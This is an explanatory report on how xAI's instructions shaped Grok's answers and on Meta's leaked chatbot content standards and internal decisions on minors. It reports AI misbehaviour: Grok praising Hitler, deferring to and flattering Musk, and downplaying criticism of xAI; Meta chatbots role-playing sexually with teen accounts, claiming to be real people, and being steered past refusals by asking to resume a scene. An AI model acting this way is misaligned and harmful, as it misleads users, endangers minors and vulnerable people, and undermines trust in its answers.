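At least one antisemitic answer seems to have come before the code update restored the retired instructions, which would mean they didn't cause it. Over the weekend, a user asked Grok whether a particular group was behind "subversive themes" in Hollywood films. Grok said yes and named Jewish executives. According to MS NOW, NBC News found that Grok had criticized "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood in an earlier response on the same subject. The published lines might have caused the change, since they told Grok to distrust the media and permitted offensive claims. However, this was one reply to a leading question, and chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Hansen also dated the prompt change to Monday, July 7, and if he was right, the answer came before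 the published lines too.

xAI seems to have suspected the published lines at first, because it temporarily withdrew the permission for politically incorrect answers after the Hitler posts. On July 15 it put the permission back. The company would hardly have done this a week after a worldwide scandal if it still thought the line was dangerous by itself. It might still have been dangerous in combination with the old instructions. One set of lines told Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and the other told it not to worry about the people who would object.

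Neither set mentions Jews or Hitler. Some of that material came from the threads Grok was answering. The rest must have come from its training, which included posts from X, as Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek. He compared the new instruction to a dial: "You turn the dial for politically incorrect, and you're going to get a flood".

Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references nobody had asked for, which gave critics another reason to doubt that users were to blame. Musk's remark about compliance doesn't explain those replies. xAI's statement explains them better, because a hateful thread could set the tone even if the question was harmless. But if the thread was harmless too, the content must have come from what the model had learned.

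xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes. This is probably true of the trigger, since no new model is needed to explain why the worst posts came within a single day. But an instruction to be blunt can only bring out what a model is able to write, and another model might have responded to the same lines with rudeness instead of praise for Hitler. The most likely account is that the old lines set off the worst replies, the published lines pushed in the same direction, and training supplied much of the content. How much each contributed is impossible to work out without the full text that the bot received.

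In a July letter, members of a congressional task force asked xAI whether it had departed from its usual process for the July 4 update and whether its tests before the release had shown any warning signs (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). Both questions are about the company's decisions. The return of the old instructions looks like a technical accident, but somebody at xAI had originally written them, and nobody bypassed the company to publish the new ones.

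### The New York Times test

The New York Times published its test of Grok's successive system prompts in September 2025. Reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions to Grok through its API, the interface that lets other software query the model, and put a system prompt from a particular date before them. The analysis covered thousands of answers.

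These are some of the examples that The Decoder took from it:

| Date | What xAI had changed | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Starting point of the comparison | Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, it declined to say "without neutral statistics" |
| July 6 | Permission to be politically incorrect | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
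| July 8 | Permission withdrawn for a few days after the Hitler posts | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
| July 11 | New order not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media | There are two genders, and the earlier idea is "subjective fluff" |

By July 11, more than half of the 41 answers had moved right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on issues such as abortion and discrimination, which leaves at most about six that hadn't moved. xAI's first correction after the Hitler posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, but the company reversed that within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

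The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions and which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. This suggests that the instructions produced the slant, because a slant from training should have appeared in the business version too.

eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) points out that studies have found that most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left on political questions. Musk could therefore argue that the prompts corrected an existing tilt. The test measures only how far the answers moved, so it can't settle where they should be. But it does show that xAI's instructions moved them, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of political neutrality unless the company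 can explain why its preferred position is the neutral one.

The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public version came from "deliberate editorial choices". The comparison supports this only in part. xAI wrote and published instructions that were clearly meant to encourage media skepticism and political incorrectness. But Musk can't have wanted a third of the answers to move left, so the overall pattern was partly a side effect. The comparison also counts the direction of each change without measuring its size, so a small change of emphasis on taxes counts as much as a reversal on abortion.

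The answers are also reconstructions. In real use, the @grok bot receives a thread, and often search results, along with the question. A reporter who sends a bare survey question through the API leaves these out. The test also depends on knowing the prompts, and the published ones never included the line that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts. The test is therefore good evidence of how the known instructions affected Grok's politics in general, but it can't explain what went wrong on July 8 or identify who asked for any of the changes.

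### "Fix that by morning"

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" in a post and said he would "fix that by morning". The next day, Grok answered the same question with "low fertility rates", according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) and eWeek. Falling birth rates are among Musk's favorite subjects.

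No one had comparable evidence against Musk in February or May. In this case, he objected to a particular answer, promised a change by a deadline, and got an answer that matched his views. Chatbot answers vary, but chance is an unlikely explanation because, of all the threats people see to Western civilization, Grok named one that its owner talks about constantly. Musk's post shows that he wanted the change, but not how xAI made it. An engineer could have edited the prompt or patched that one question.

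Grok's answer to the question about political violence changed in the same way, but more slowly. Musk complained in June, xAI changed the prompt in July, and under the new prompt Grok said the left was more violent. heise online notes that Grok sometimes seemed to adopt Musk's wording shortly after he promised a fix.

None of this required anyone to break a rule. Musk runs the company, and an engineer who changes a prompt at his request is doing his job. But Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticized Musk and his positions every day. Musk could easily get one embarrassing answer changed by the next morning, but it was much harder to change how Grok handled thousands of questions that nobody at xAI had thought of, as the leftward shift on social issues shows.

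### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the model turned out to look up Musk's views before answering some questions, though xAI said it had not told Grok to do so. When one user asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer, Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before responding. In *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Techdirt credited the discovery to Willison and called it more revealing than the Hitler posts.

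The news agency AFP repeated the experiment with other questions, in a report carried by SpaceDaily. When AFP asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts. It found that his latest posts didn't mention the race, so it compared the candidates with what it took to be his views. It said Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, however, Grok didn't refer to Musk. It also denied being programmed to consult him.

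xAI gave its explanation on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a user asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinions. It also knows that it is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order to "align itself with the company". To stop this, xAI added a line to the prompt which says that responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

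xAI's explanation fits the behavior well. Grok searched for Musk mainly when users pressed it for a personal opinion, which is where such reasoning would come up. A general order to follow Musk should have affected many more answers. eWeek reports that one July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, which would contradict xAI. But it doesn't quote such an instruction, and the same article wrongly says that xAI blamed a rogue employee for the Hitler posts. xAI's account is better supported, but the July failure had just shown that the published prompts didn't contain everything the @grok bot received.

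If xAI is right, Grok agreed with Musk on Israel without being told to, because its training had led it to treat its owner's opinions as a reasonable substitute for its own and the company had given it a tool to look them up. Users would have seen the same result if an engineer had written an instruction to agree with him.

### Flattery and a "non-woke" model

Later changes in Grok's behavior are harder to trace to an instruction. In late 2025, users found that it would praise Musk in almost any comparison. It called him smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*. When asked about the 1998 football draft, it ranked him above the quarterback Peyton Manning. In *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'*, 404 Media wrote that xAI had "seemingly" reprogrammed the chatbot.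 The suspicion was natural after the fixes announced that summer, but neither outlet identified a changed line in Grok's instructions or a person who had ordered a change, and the flattery could also have come from training.

In early 2026, Musk promoted the new Grok 4.20 as "BASED", a slang word of approval on the online right. He posted a comparison in which four chatbots were asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude said yes, Gemini called the matter complex and Grok said no. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the model was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" and was the only "non-woke" AI, according to *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. xAI stated its aim openly, but the statement doesn't show whether it pursued that aim through the prompt, training or both. A few screenshots chosen by Musk are also poor evidence of how the model usually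 behaves.

### Measuring the drift

Timoneda made a more careful comparison, in which scripted users talked to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Each user revealed political views on abortion over several messages, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each kind of user had 50 conversations. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (a complete ban) to 10 (legal in all cases).

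Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted to liberals, who got scores between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still gave strong conservatives answers close to a ban, at 0.83. It was also more willing than Grok 3 to answer conservatives. The score for moderate conservatives went against the rightward trend, rising from 1.9 to 3.58. Some of these averages are based on few answers, because both versions usually refused to take a side.

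An ordinary bias score would have hidden most of this, because the two versions have similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72, when refusals count as a neutral 5. Timoneda says that the data show a shift between releases but not whether xAI intended it, though the shift matches Musk's public statements. In a separate test on climate change, Grok 4.3 stayed close to the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, averaging 9.64 out of 10. With strong skeptics, the average fell to 6.78. That looks more like a tendency to please conservative users than fixed opinions.

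Timoneda could compare the versions only because he had saved the February conversations, since Grok 3 is no longer available for testing. Kröger and Barkett had both the original and the altered version of Grok 4's prompt and could generate as many answers as they needed. Their method is harder to apply when someone suspects an unannounced change, because that person usually has only the new version.

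Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, provides a different kind of evidence. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a program to estimate whether the writer of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican politicians' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The same was true of 53% of 590 Democrats' biographies, but their average shift was close to zero. By November, a given difference in how conservative politicians were corresponded to about twice as large a difference in their biographies' scores on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. As a result, biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and those of the most conservative leaned further right.

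Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's political allies received favorable treatment. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The shifts were 0.172 and 0.156, well within the margin of error of each other. This counts against the idea that xAI tilts everything its model writes toward Musk's immediate interests, although the sample could have been too small to detect a small favor. The result is little evidence about the chatbot, which works under different instructions. The program also can't reliably distinguish a biased sentence from a neutral description of a politician's views.

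Models can also favor their makers at companies where nobody has announced a fix. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favorably each company's models discussed its own controversies than other companies'. A score of 1 would mean complete loyalty, and xAI's models scored 0.15. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also favored their makers, while the study found no evidence that models from Google, Meta and Alibaba did. Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended the favoritism.

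One of the stories Finke and Casper used was a blog post about Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions. They asked Grok 4.3 what a reader should do differently about xAI after reading it, and told it not to hedge. Grok answered "No changes needed" and called the searches a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was especially favorable, so it isn't typical of how Grok discusses the company.

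## What did Meta's internal chatbot standards allow, and who approved them?

Meta's content standards allowed the people who trained its chatbots to accept romantic conversations with children, racist arguments and invented medical claims. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it. Meta called the passages on children a mistake and removed them in August 2025, after Reuters asked about them. Nobody at Meta claimed that an employee had bypassed review to add them.

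### A floor for chatbot answers

Jeff Horwitz revealed the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in two Reuters stories on August 14, 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes both stories in full. The document covers Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

The standards consist largely of examples that pair a user's request with possible replies or images, label these acceptable or unacceptable, and sometimes give a reason. They don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explained that an acceptable answer might be a little unfortunate, but Meta wouldn't tinker with the model because of it.

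This is a reasonable way to write a rulebook, because a chatbot gives many clumsy answers and no company can retrain it over each one. But the "ideal or even preferable" caveat doesn't excuse much. The writers still had to decide which answers were bad enough to correct, and they decided that romantic conversations with children were not among them.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Meta's response in August 2025 |
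|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | Romantic or sensual conversation; remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Removed the permissions and called them erroneous |
| Protected groups | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech | No comment |
| False claims about people | An article alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia, with a note that this is untrue | The same article without the note | No comment |
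| Advice | A false statement that doctors treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals | Definitive medical, legal or financial advice, with words such as "I recommend" | Left the permission for false information in place |
| Images of public figures | Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish, in reply to a request for a topless picture | The topless picture | No comment |
| Violent images | A boy punching a girl; adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | One small girl impaling another; death or gore in a picture of an old man being hurt | No comment |

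### Children

The main rule on minors allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that are "romantic or sensual". The document listed acceptable sample lines for romantic role-play with a minor, some of them physically intimate. Another entry allowed the chatbot to admire the body of a user who claimed to be eight years old, and Horwitz told Hendrix that the document explained why this was acceptable.

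The standards did set a limit, but the ban that Reuters quoted covered only descriptions of children under 13 as sexually desirable. A contractor who read it literally could have concluded that the same description of a 14-year-old was acceptable. Meta offers its chatbots to users aged 13 and older, so the strictest rule covered only children too young to be allowed to use them, and teenage users had less protection.

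Senator Ed Markey (2025), in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, found it odd that the document kept using examples with children when Meta says it keeps them off its platforms. Children lie about their age, and a chatbot needs some rule for a user who admits to being eight, which could innocently explain the examples, but the obvious rule would have been to refuse.

### Race, falsehoods and pictures

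The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". It's hard to see what the ban still covered if the chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are intellectually inferior. Perhaps the writers had slurs or calls for violence in mind. They may also have wanted the chatbot to help users who study or rebut racist arguments, although the sample request was only for the argument itself.

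The standards allowed Meta AI to invent a damaging story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue. A label doesn't help with a sexual image, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real, so the standards made no such exception for the requests about Swift. The chatbot was supposed to reject outright the requests for a picture of her with exaggerated breasts and for a fully naked picture. For the third request, it could produce the image with the fish.

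The standards accepted a chatbot's claim that crystals are the usual treatment for cancer because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A document about risk should distinguish between a wrong date and a wrong cancer treatment. Taken literally, the standards were stricter about firmly recommending chemotherapy than about describing crystals as the usual therapy. It did make some sense not to count every error as a violation. Language models often make factual errors, and marking them all would have taken up most of the contractors' time. Another team could be responsible for accuracy.

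That reasoning also permits anything the rules don't forbid, so the document's omissions matter as much as its entries. Reuters found no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. The second story in the Pulitzer Prizes collection is about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke and was becoming confused. In March 2025 he exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a companion chatbot whose persona Meta had created. It flirted with him, told him repeatedly that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. The chat had a notice at the top that the messages came from an AI and might be inaccurate, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen.

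Meta declined to comment on his death. The case doesn't show that anyone trained the chatbot to claim it was human, and a model playing a character may make that claim without such training. But a contractor who saw such a reply would have had no basis in the standards for marking it down.

### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would accept some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and a company whose own system produces it. She said the law hadn't settled the legal consequences of this difference, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

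The distinction weakens a defense Meta could otherwise borrow from social media platforms, which can say they leave up offensive posts because they don't want to police what people think. A racist paragraph written by Meta AI doesn't involve a user's opinion in the same way. The user asked for the text, but Meta's model generated it, and Meta's staff had decided in advance to allow it.

When a chatbot flirts with a child, the company's product is taking part in the conversation, so it can't be defended as just a writing tool. That defense has some force when an adult asks for a text, such as a racist essay, because nobody expects a word processor to block one.

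Meta's rules for its chatbots were stricter than its rules for users on celebrity images, but looser on romantic conversation with children. Horwitz was fairly sure that a user could post a homemade picture of Swift that Meta AI wasn't allowed to generate. He was also confident that Meta would not allow a user to talk to a child in the way its standards accepted from a chatbot.

### How a rule becomes a reply

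If a user says she is 14 and the chatbot flirts with her, the contractor who rates the reply compares it with the closest example in the standards and marks the reply acceptable. Developers usually train the model to avoid replies marked unacceptable, so this step does not discourage it from flirting again.

Marking flirtation as acceptable doesn't by itself teach a model to flirt. Something else has to favor flirting, such as ratings from people who enjoy it or instructions to stay in character. Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's wish to make people spend more time with its chatbots. If training rewarded engaging answers, flirtation could spread as flattery did in ChatGPT after OpenAI began rewarding answers that users liked, and the standards would not have stopped it.

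The standards can also change what a safety test finds. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers pose as 14-year-olds in 1,000 conversations, and the chatbot is romantic in 300 and sexually explicit in another 20. The testers would report a failure rate of 2% if the standards prohibit only explicit replies, but 32% if they also prohibit romance. The chatbot is the same in both cases, but a manager who sees the 2% figure would have little reason to intervene.

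There is little documentation of how closely Meta followed this general pattern. Horwitz called the standards "an operational document" and said Meta was using it to train the model, which fits the document's stated purpose. But neither his stories nor the interview includes a rating sheet or a training example in which a contractor approved a romantic reply to a child. In September 2025, Markey was still asking Meta how it used the document during development, how new examples got into it and whether the employees who try to provoke bad answers had access to it. The standards are good evidence of what Meta was prepared to accept, but weaker evidence of why a particular chatbot said what it did.

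Willison found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because papers like this are some of the best available documentation of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. They document the limits, but finding out what the chatbots did within or beyond those limits required talking to them.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests

Horwitz had already reported on Meta's chatbots at his previous newspaper, The Wall Street Journal. For *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, published in April 2025, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations over several months, beginning in January, with Meta AI and with companion chatbots that users had built with Meta's tools. The testers posed as people of different ages, and some of their Instagram accounts were registered to 13-year-olds.

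Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with those accounts even when the tester began by stating an age and a school grade, and it often worked the user's age into the story. It also did this in the voices of celebrities such as the wrestler John Cena, although Meta had assured them it would prevent such use. Some user-made chatbots played minors in sexual scenarios with adults.

Meta AI often resisted, refusing some requests and steering other underage users toward harmless scenes, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get around this by asking it to go back to the previous scene, even though it evidently had some rule against continuing that scene. A rule that lets a model start a romance with a teenager but makes it stop at a certain point is harder to follow than a rule against starting one.

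A Meta spokesman called the use that the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products". Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things* that the company didn't deny the behavior. The spokesman had a point about frequency, since the Journal was looking for failures and didn't report how often they occurred. But a Meta employee had also found failures easy to produce, writing in an internal note that the AI would "violate its rules and produce inappropriate content" within a few prompts, even for a user who said she was 13.

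The note also suggests that the most explicit conversations went beyond what Meta's rules allowed at the time, so the standards can't fully explain them. In the 2026 trial of New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, said that the chatbots had broken the company's content policies almost two thirds of the time in internal tests, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. If those tests used prompts meant to provoke violations, the share in ordinary conversations would be much lower. Either way, Meta had a rule that permitted too much and a model that didn't reliably follow its rules.

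After the Journal shared its findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and gave teenagers a separate version that refused to go beyond kissing. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often allowed sexual scenarios with users who merely said they were underage.

### Can an approved rule be an error?

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit content that sexualizes children, as well as sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but conceded that Meta had enforced the policies inconsistently. Horwitz told Hendrix that, according to Meta, senior policy staff had never really intended to authorize such conversations.

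The approval recorded in the document counts against this, but the two can be compatible. Meta may have had a general policy against sexualizing children, and somebody may have written examples that contradicted it. Lawyers and managers who sign off on more than 200 pages don't necessarily read every example. They may also have approved an earlier version, before someone added the passages. Reuters reported which departments had approved the document, but not who approved each entry or when. Markey was trying to fill this gap when he asked how Meta adds examples.

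If that is what happened, the passages were a mistake only in the sense that the approval process failed. Somebody chose the ages, wrote samples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and explained why one of them was acceptable. For the contractors, the standards were the policy. A general prohibition elsewhere in the company would have been little help to a contractor who looked up a specific example and found it listed as acceptable.

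Meta's own conduct in April is harder to reconcile with Stone's statement. After a newspaper confronted it with its chatbots' behavior toward minors, Meta deliberately introduced a restriction that made Meta AI stop at kissing, which still allowed teenagers romantic scenes up to that point. Less than four months later, it said that permission to engage children in romantic role-play had been an error. The policies Stone described ban "sexualized" content, and Meta might have thought that a kiss with a 15-year-old fell short of that. But in that case, romance with teenagers was consistent with its policies, and only some of the passages were erroneous.

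Meta also had several chances to find the mistake. The Journal showed it transcripts in February. In May, attorneys general's offices from 28 states asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow romantic role-play and whether minors could still use it, in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The passages were still in the standards when Reuters sent its questions in August. Perhaps nobody thought to check the contractors' rulebook, which would be careless but more believable than nobody at Meta knowing that its chatbots flirted with teenagers.

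Meta had most likely accepted romantic chats with teenagers as part of the product, and the entries about young children probably went further than its leaders would have defended in public. Meta could have supported its claim that the passages violated its policies by publishing those policies, but it declined to give Reuters even the revised standards.

### How long the rules applied

Reuters sent Meta its questions in early August 2025, and Meta had removed the passages by the time the stories appeared on August 14. By September, new rules prohibited sensual content with teenagers, according to Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026).

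No comparable evidence shows when the passages entered the document. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta at first kept strict limits on racy conversation and loosened them after a hacker conference in 2023, so a permission for romantic role-play is probably no older than that. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports that Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024, while its staff were arguing about romance and minors. The passages could date from then or from any time in the following year and a half, and they may have been in force for a few weeks or for almost two years.

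The day after the Reuters stories, Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and version of the standards, along with records of who decided to remove or revise any part of them, when and why. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) also covers the guidelines Meta gave its evaluators. Dated drafts would show when the permission first appeared and whether the approvals came before or after it.

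## How were Meta's rules for minors decided, and how were they rewritten?

In early 2024, safety staff at Meta objected to romantic chatbots that involved minors, and other employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. These messages became public in a court case in January 2026. By then, Meta had banned romantic chats, which its rules had previously allowed. Leaked documents showed that the new rules also stopped its chatbots from advising teenagers on sexual health or helping them get an abortion. In January 2026, Meta also announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, its name for companion chatbots.

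### The messages of early 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on its platforms. Meta released its companion chatbots soon afterwards, and they became part of the case late. In October 2025, Meta argued that it was "entirely infeasible" to hand over chatbot records four months before the trial. Torrez won that dispute at a hearing on November 7, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). On January 26, 2026, a filing with internal Meta emails and messages became public, and Newsmax carried a Reuters report that quotes it.

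One dispute was over whether to allow romantic chatbots that played minors for adult users. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't consider such a product "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them. In a February message, an employee whose name is withheld in the filing said Zuckerberg thought adults shouldn't be able to use underage chatbots for romance and wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

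Staff also disagreed about romantic chatbots for teenagers themselves. According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to emphasize "choice and non-censorship", be "less restrictive than proposed", and allow adults racier conversations about sex. Reuters doesn't quote the proposal he found too strict, so his remark could have been about adults, teenagers or both.

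In March, two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 could use. One of them wrote that staff had pushed hard for a way for parents to turn generative AI off, but that the managers responsible for Meta's generative AI "pushed back stating Mark decision."

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, also had doubts, fearing that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, and he predicted an inevitable backlash. He objected partly out of concern for Meta's reputation, while Sinha and Davis objected to the product itself.

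### Second-hand evidence

New Mexico claims in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected the recommendations of its safety staff. The messages support the claim about parental controls but not about underage chatbots, which Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to ban, as Sinha and Davis did.

None of the documents that the state cited includes a message or memo by Zuckerberg. An employee may have misunderstood him, or someone summarizing a meeting may have recorded a passing remark as policy. The phrase "Mark decision" could refer to a clear order, or to a general preference for fewer restrictions that managers applied to parental controls because they wanted to release the product without them. Employees may also have cited the chief executive to end an argument.

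Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". Any filing by one side in a lawsuit may be selective, and the state had no reason to include a message in which safety staff got their way, or in which Zuckerberg rejected one design for parental controls and asked for a better one.

But Stone then relied on the same documents, saying they "clearly show" Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create underage ones for romance. This evidence was also second-hand. If Meta accepts one employee's message as evidence that Zuckerberg ordered a restriction, it can't easily dismiss another employee's message that he refused one. Stone's defense also implies that the chief executive personally decided what the chatbots could discuss with teenagers.

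In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that it was building further tools. This was Meta's second chance to dispute the story about parental controls, but the quoted statement doesn't deny that Zuckerberg had rejected them in 2024. He probably did, or at least said something that his managers reasonably took as a rejection.

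### Who could overrule whom

The messages suggest that safety staff could object and propose limits, but that AI product managers could reject a proposal by citing Zuckerberg. In the documents, even Clegg, one of the company's most senior executives, warned against a plan but apparently could not stop it. No message that Reuters quotes shows a safety employee blocking a feature that the product managers wanted, although Meta's opponent selected the messages and would have been unlikely to include one.

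Meta's chatbots didn't reliably follow Zuckerberg's own restrictions either. About a year later, The Wall Street Journal's tests found explicit chats with young teenagers' accounts and chatbots that played minors for adults. He had reportedly wanted to prevent both. Either somebody dropped his instructions or the chatbots didn't follow them. It's much easier to decide against building parental controls than to make a language model refuse every explicit conversation with a teenager.

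Meta claimed that the romantic passages in its content standards were an error. According to the February message, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations, and only for "at least younger teens". That is compatible with a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a 15-year-old but not describe sex. Staff were also openly developing romantic chatbots for teenagers in March, so it is less likely that the standards permitted romance with teenagers by mistake. But no one in the quoted messages mentions the standards or defends flirting with an eight-year-old, so the entries about young children remain unexplained.

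### What the trial added

The trial began in February 2026, and in its fourth week jurors watched a deposition that Zuckerberg had recorded the year before. *New Mexico jurors watch Zuckerberg deposition in Meta child safety bellwether trial* (2026), an Associated Press article published by WTOP News, describes a similar decision, though it doesn't mention chatbots. Zuckerberg lifted Instagram's temporary ban on filters that change people's faces in ways that seemed to promote plastic surgery.

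Zuckerberg said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" and spoke of constant pressure to censor Meta's services. He also said the anecdotal examples people had given him weren't clear evidence of harm. His reasoning closely resembles the "choice and non-censorship" in the February 2024 meeting summary. Because these are his own words, they make the summary more credible, but they don't confirm what he decided about parental controls.

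Zuckerberg also conceded that he had once set goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on Meta's platform. He said the company had mostly focused on other measures since about 2017, well before it built the companion chatbots. Unless the AI group had its own goals, his account contradicts the current and former employees who told Reuters that Meta's chatbot policies reflected a wish to keep people engaged.

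The expert testimony described in *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* was about how often the chatbots broke Meta's rules, not who set them. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found against Meta in March, but the lawsuit covered far more than chatbots, and the verdict doesn't establish who set the rules.

### From permission to ban

Meta began rewriting its rules in August 2025. It removed the passages on romance with children, left others unrevised and kept the new version confidential. A representative told Engadget that the offending passages had been hypotheticals, not policy. This is a weak defense, because Meta used hypothetical examples in the standards to tell contractors what to accept.

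Meta then announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The announcement gave parents a rough idea of what would change, but a contractor needs to know which topics count as sensitive and whether the chatbot may mention them at all.

In September, Business Insider obtained guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarizes them. They still sorted content into acceptable and unacceptable, but they now prohibited romantic role-play if the user was a minor or if a user of any age asked the chatbot to play one. Sinha and Davis had wanted the second ban 20 months earlier. It's unclear whether the older standards already contained it. If they didn't, Zuckerberg's reported instruction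 from February 2024 was missing from the contractors' rules until this revision.

The guidelines allowed a chatbot to discuss child sexual abuse with a user who brought it up, but not to produce anything that enabled, encouraged or endorsed it. A ban on the whole subject would force the chatbot to turn away a child who wanted to report an abuser.

Another, broader rule barred advice to minors about physical contact that might be romantic or intimate. Taken literally, it would stop a chatbot from answering a 16-year-old who asks how to tell whether a date wants to be kissed. Meta had good reason to stop its chatbots from role-playing as a minor's date, but that reason doesn't apply to a question about someone else's consent.

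### Sexual health and abortion

The rules for users under 18 that Mother Jones obtained went further in the same direction. They also date from September 2025, and their wording is so similar to the guidelines in Business Insider that both probably came from the same revision. They banned content that describes or encourages sexual or "sensual" acts. Under these rules, chatbots were to refer teenagers who asked about suicide or self-harm to mental health resources, and those who asked about eating disorders to a hotline and a trained counselor.

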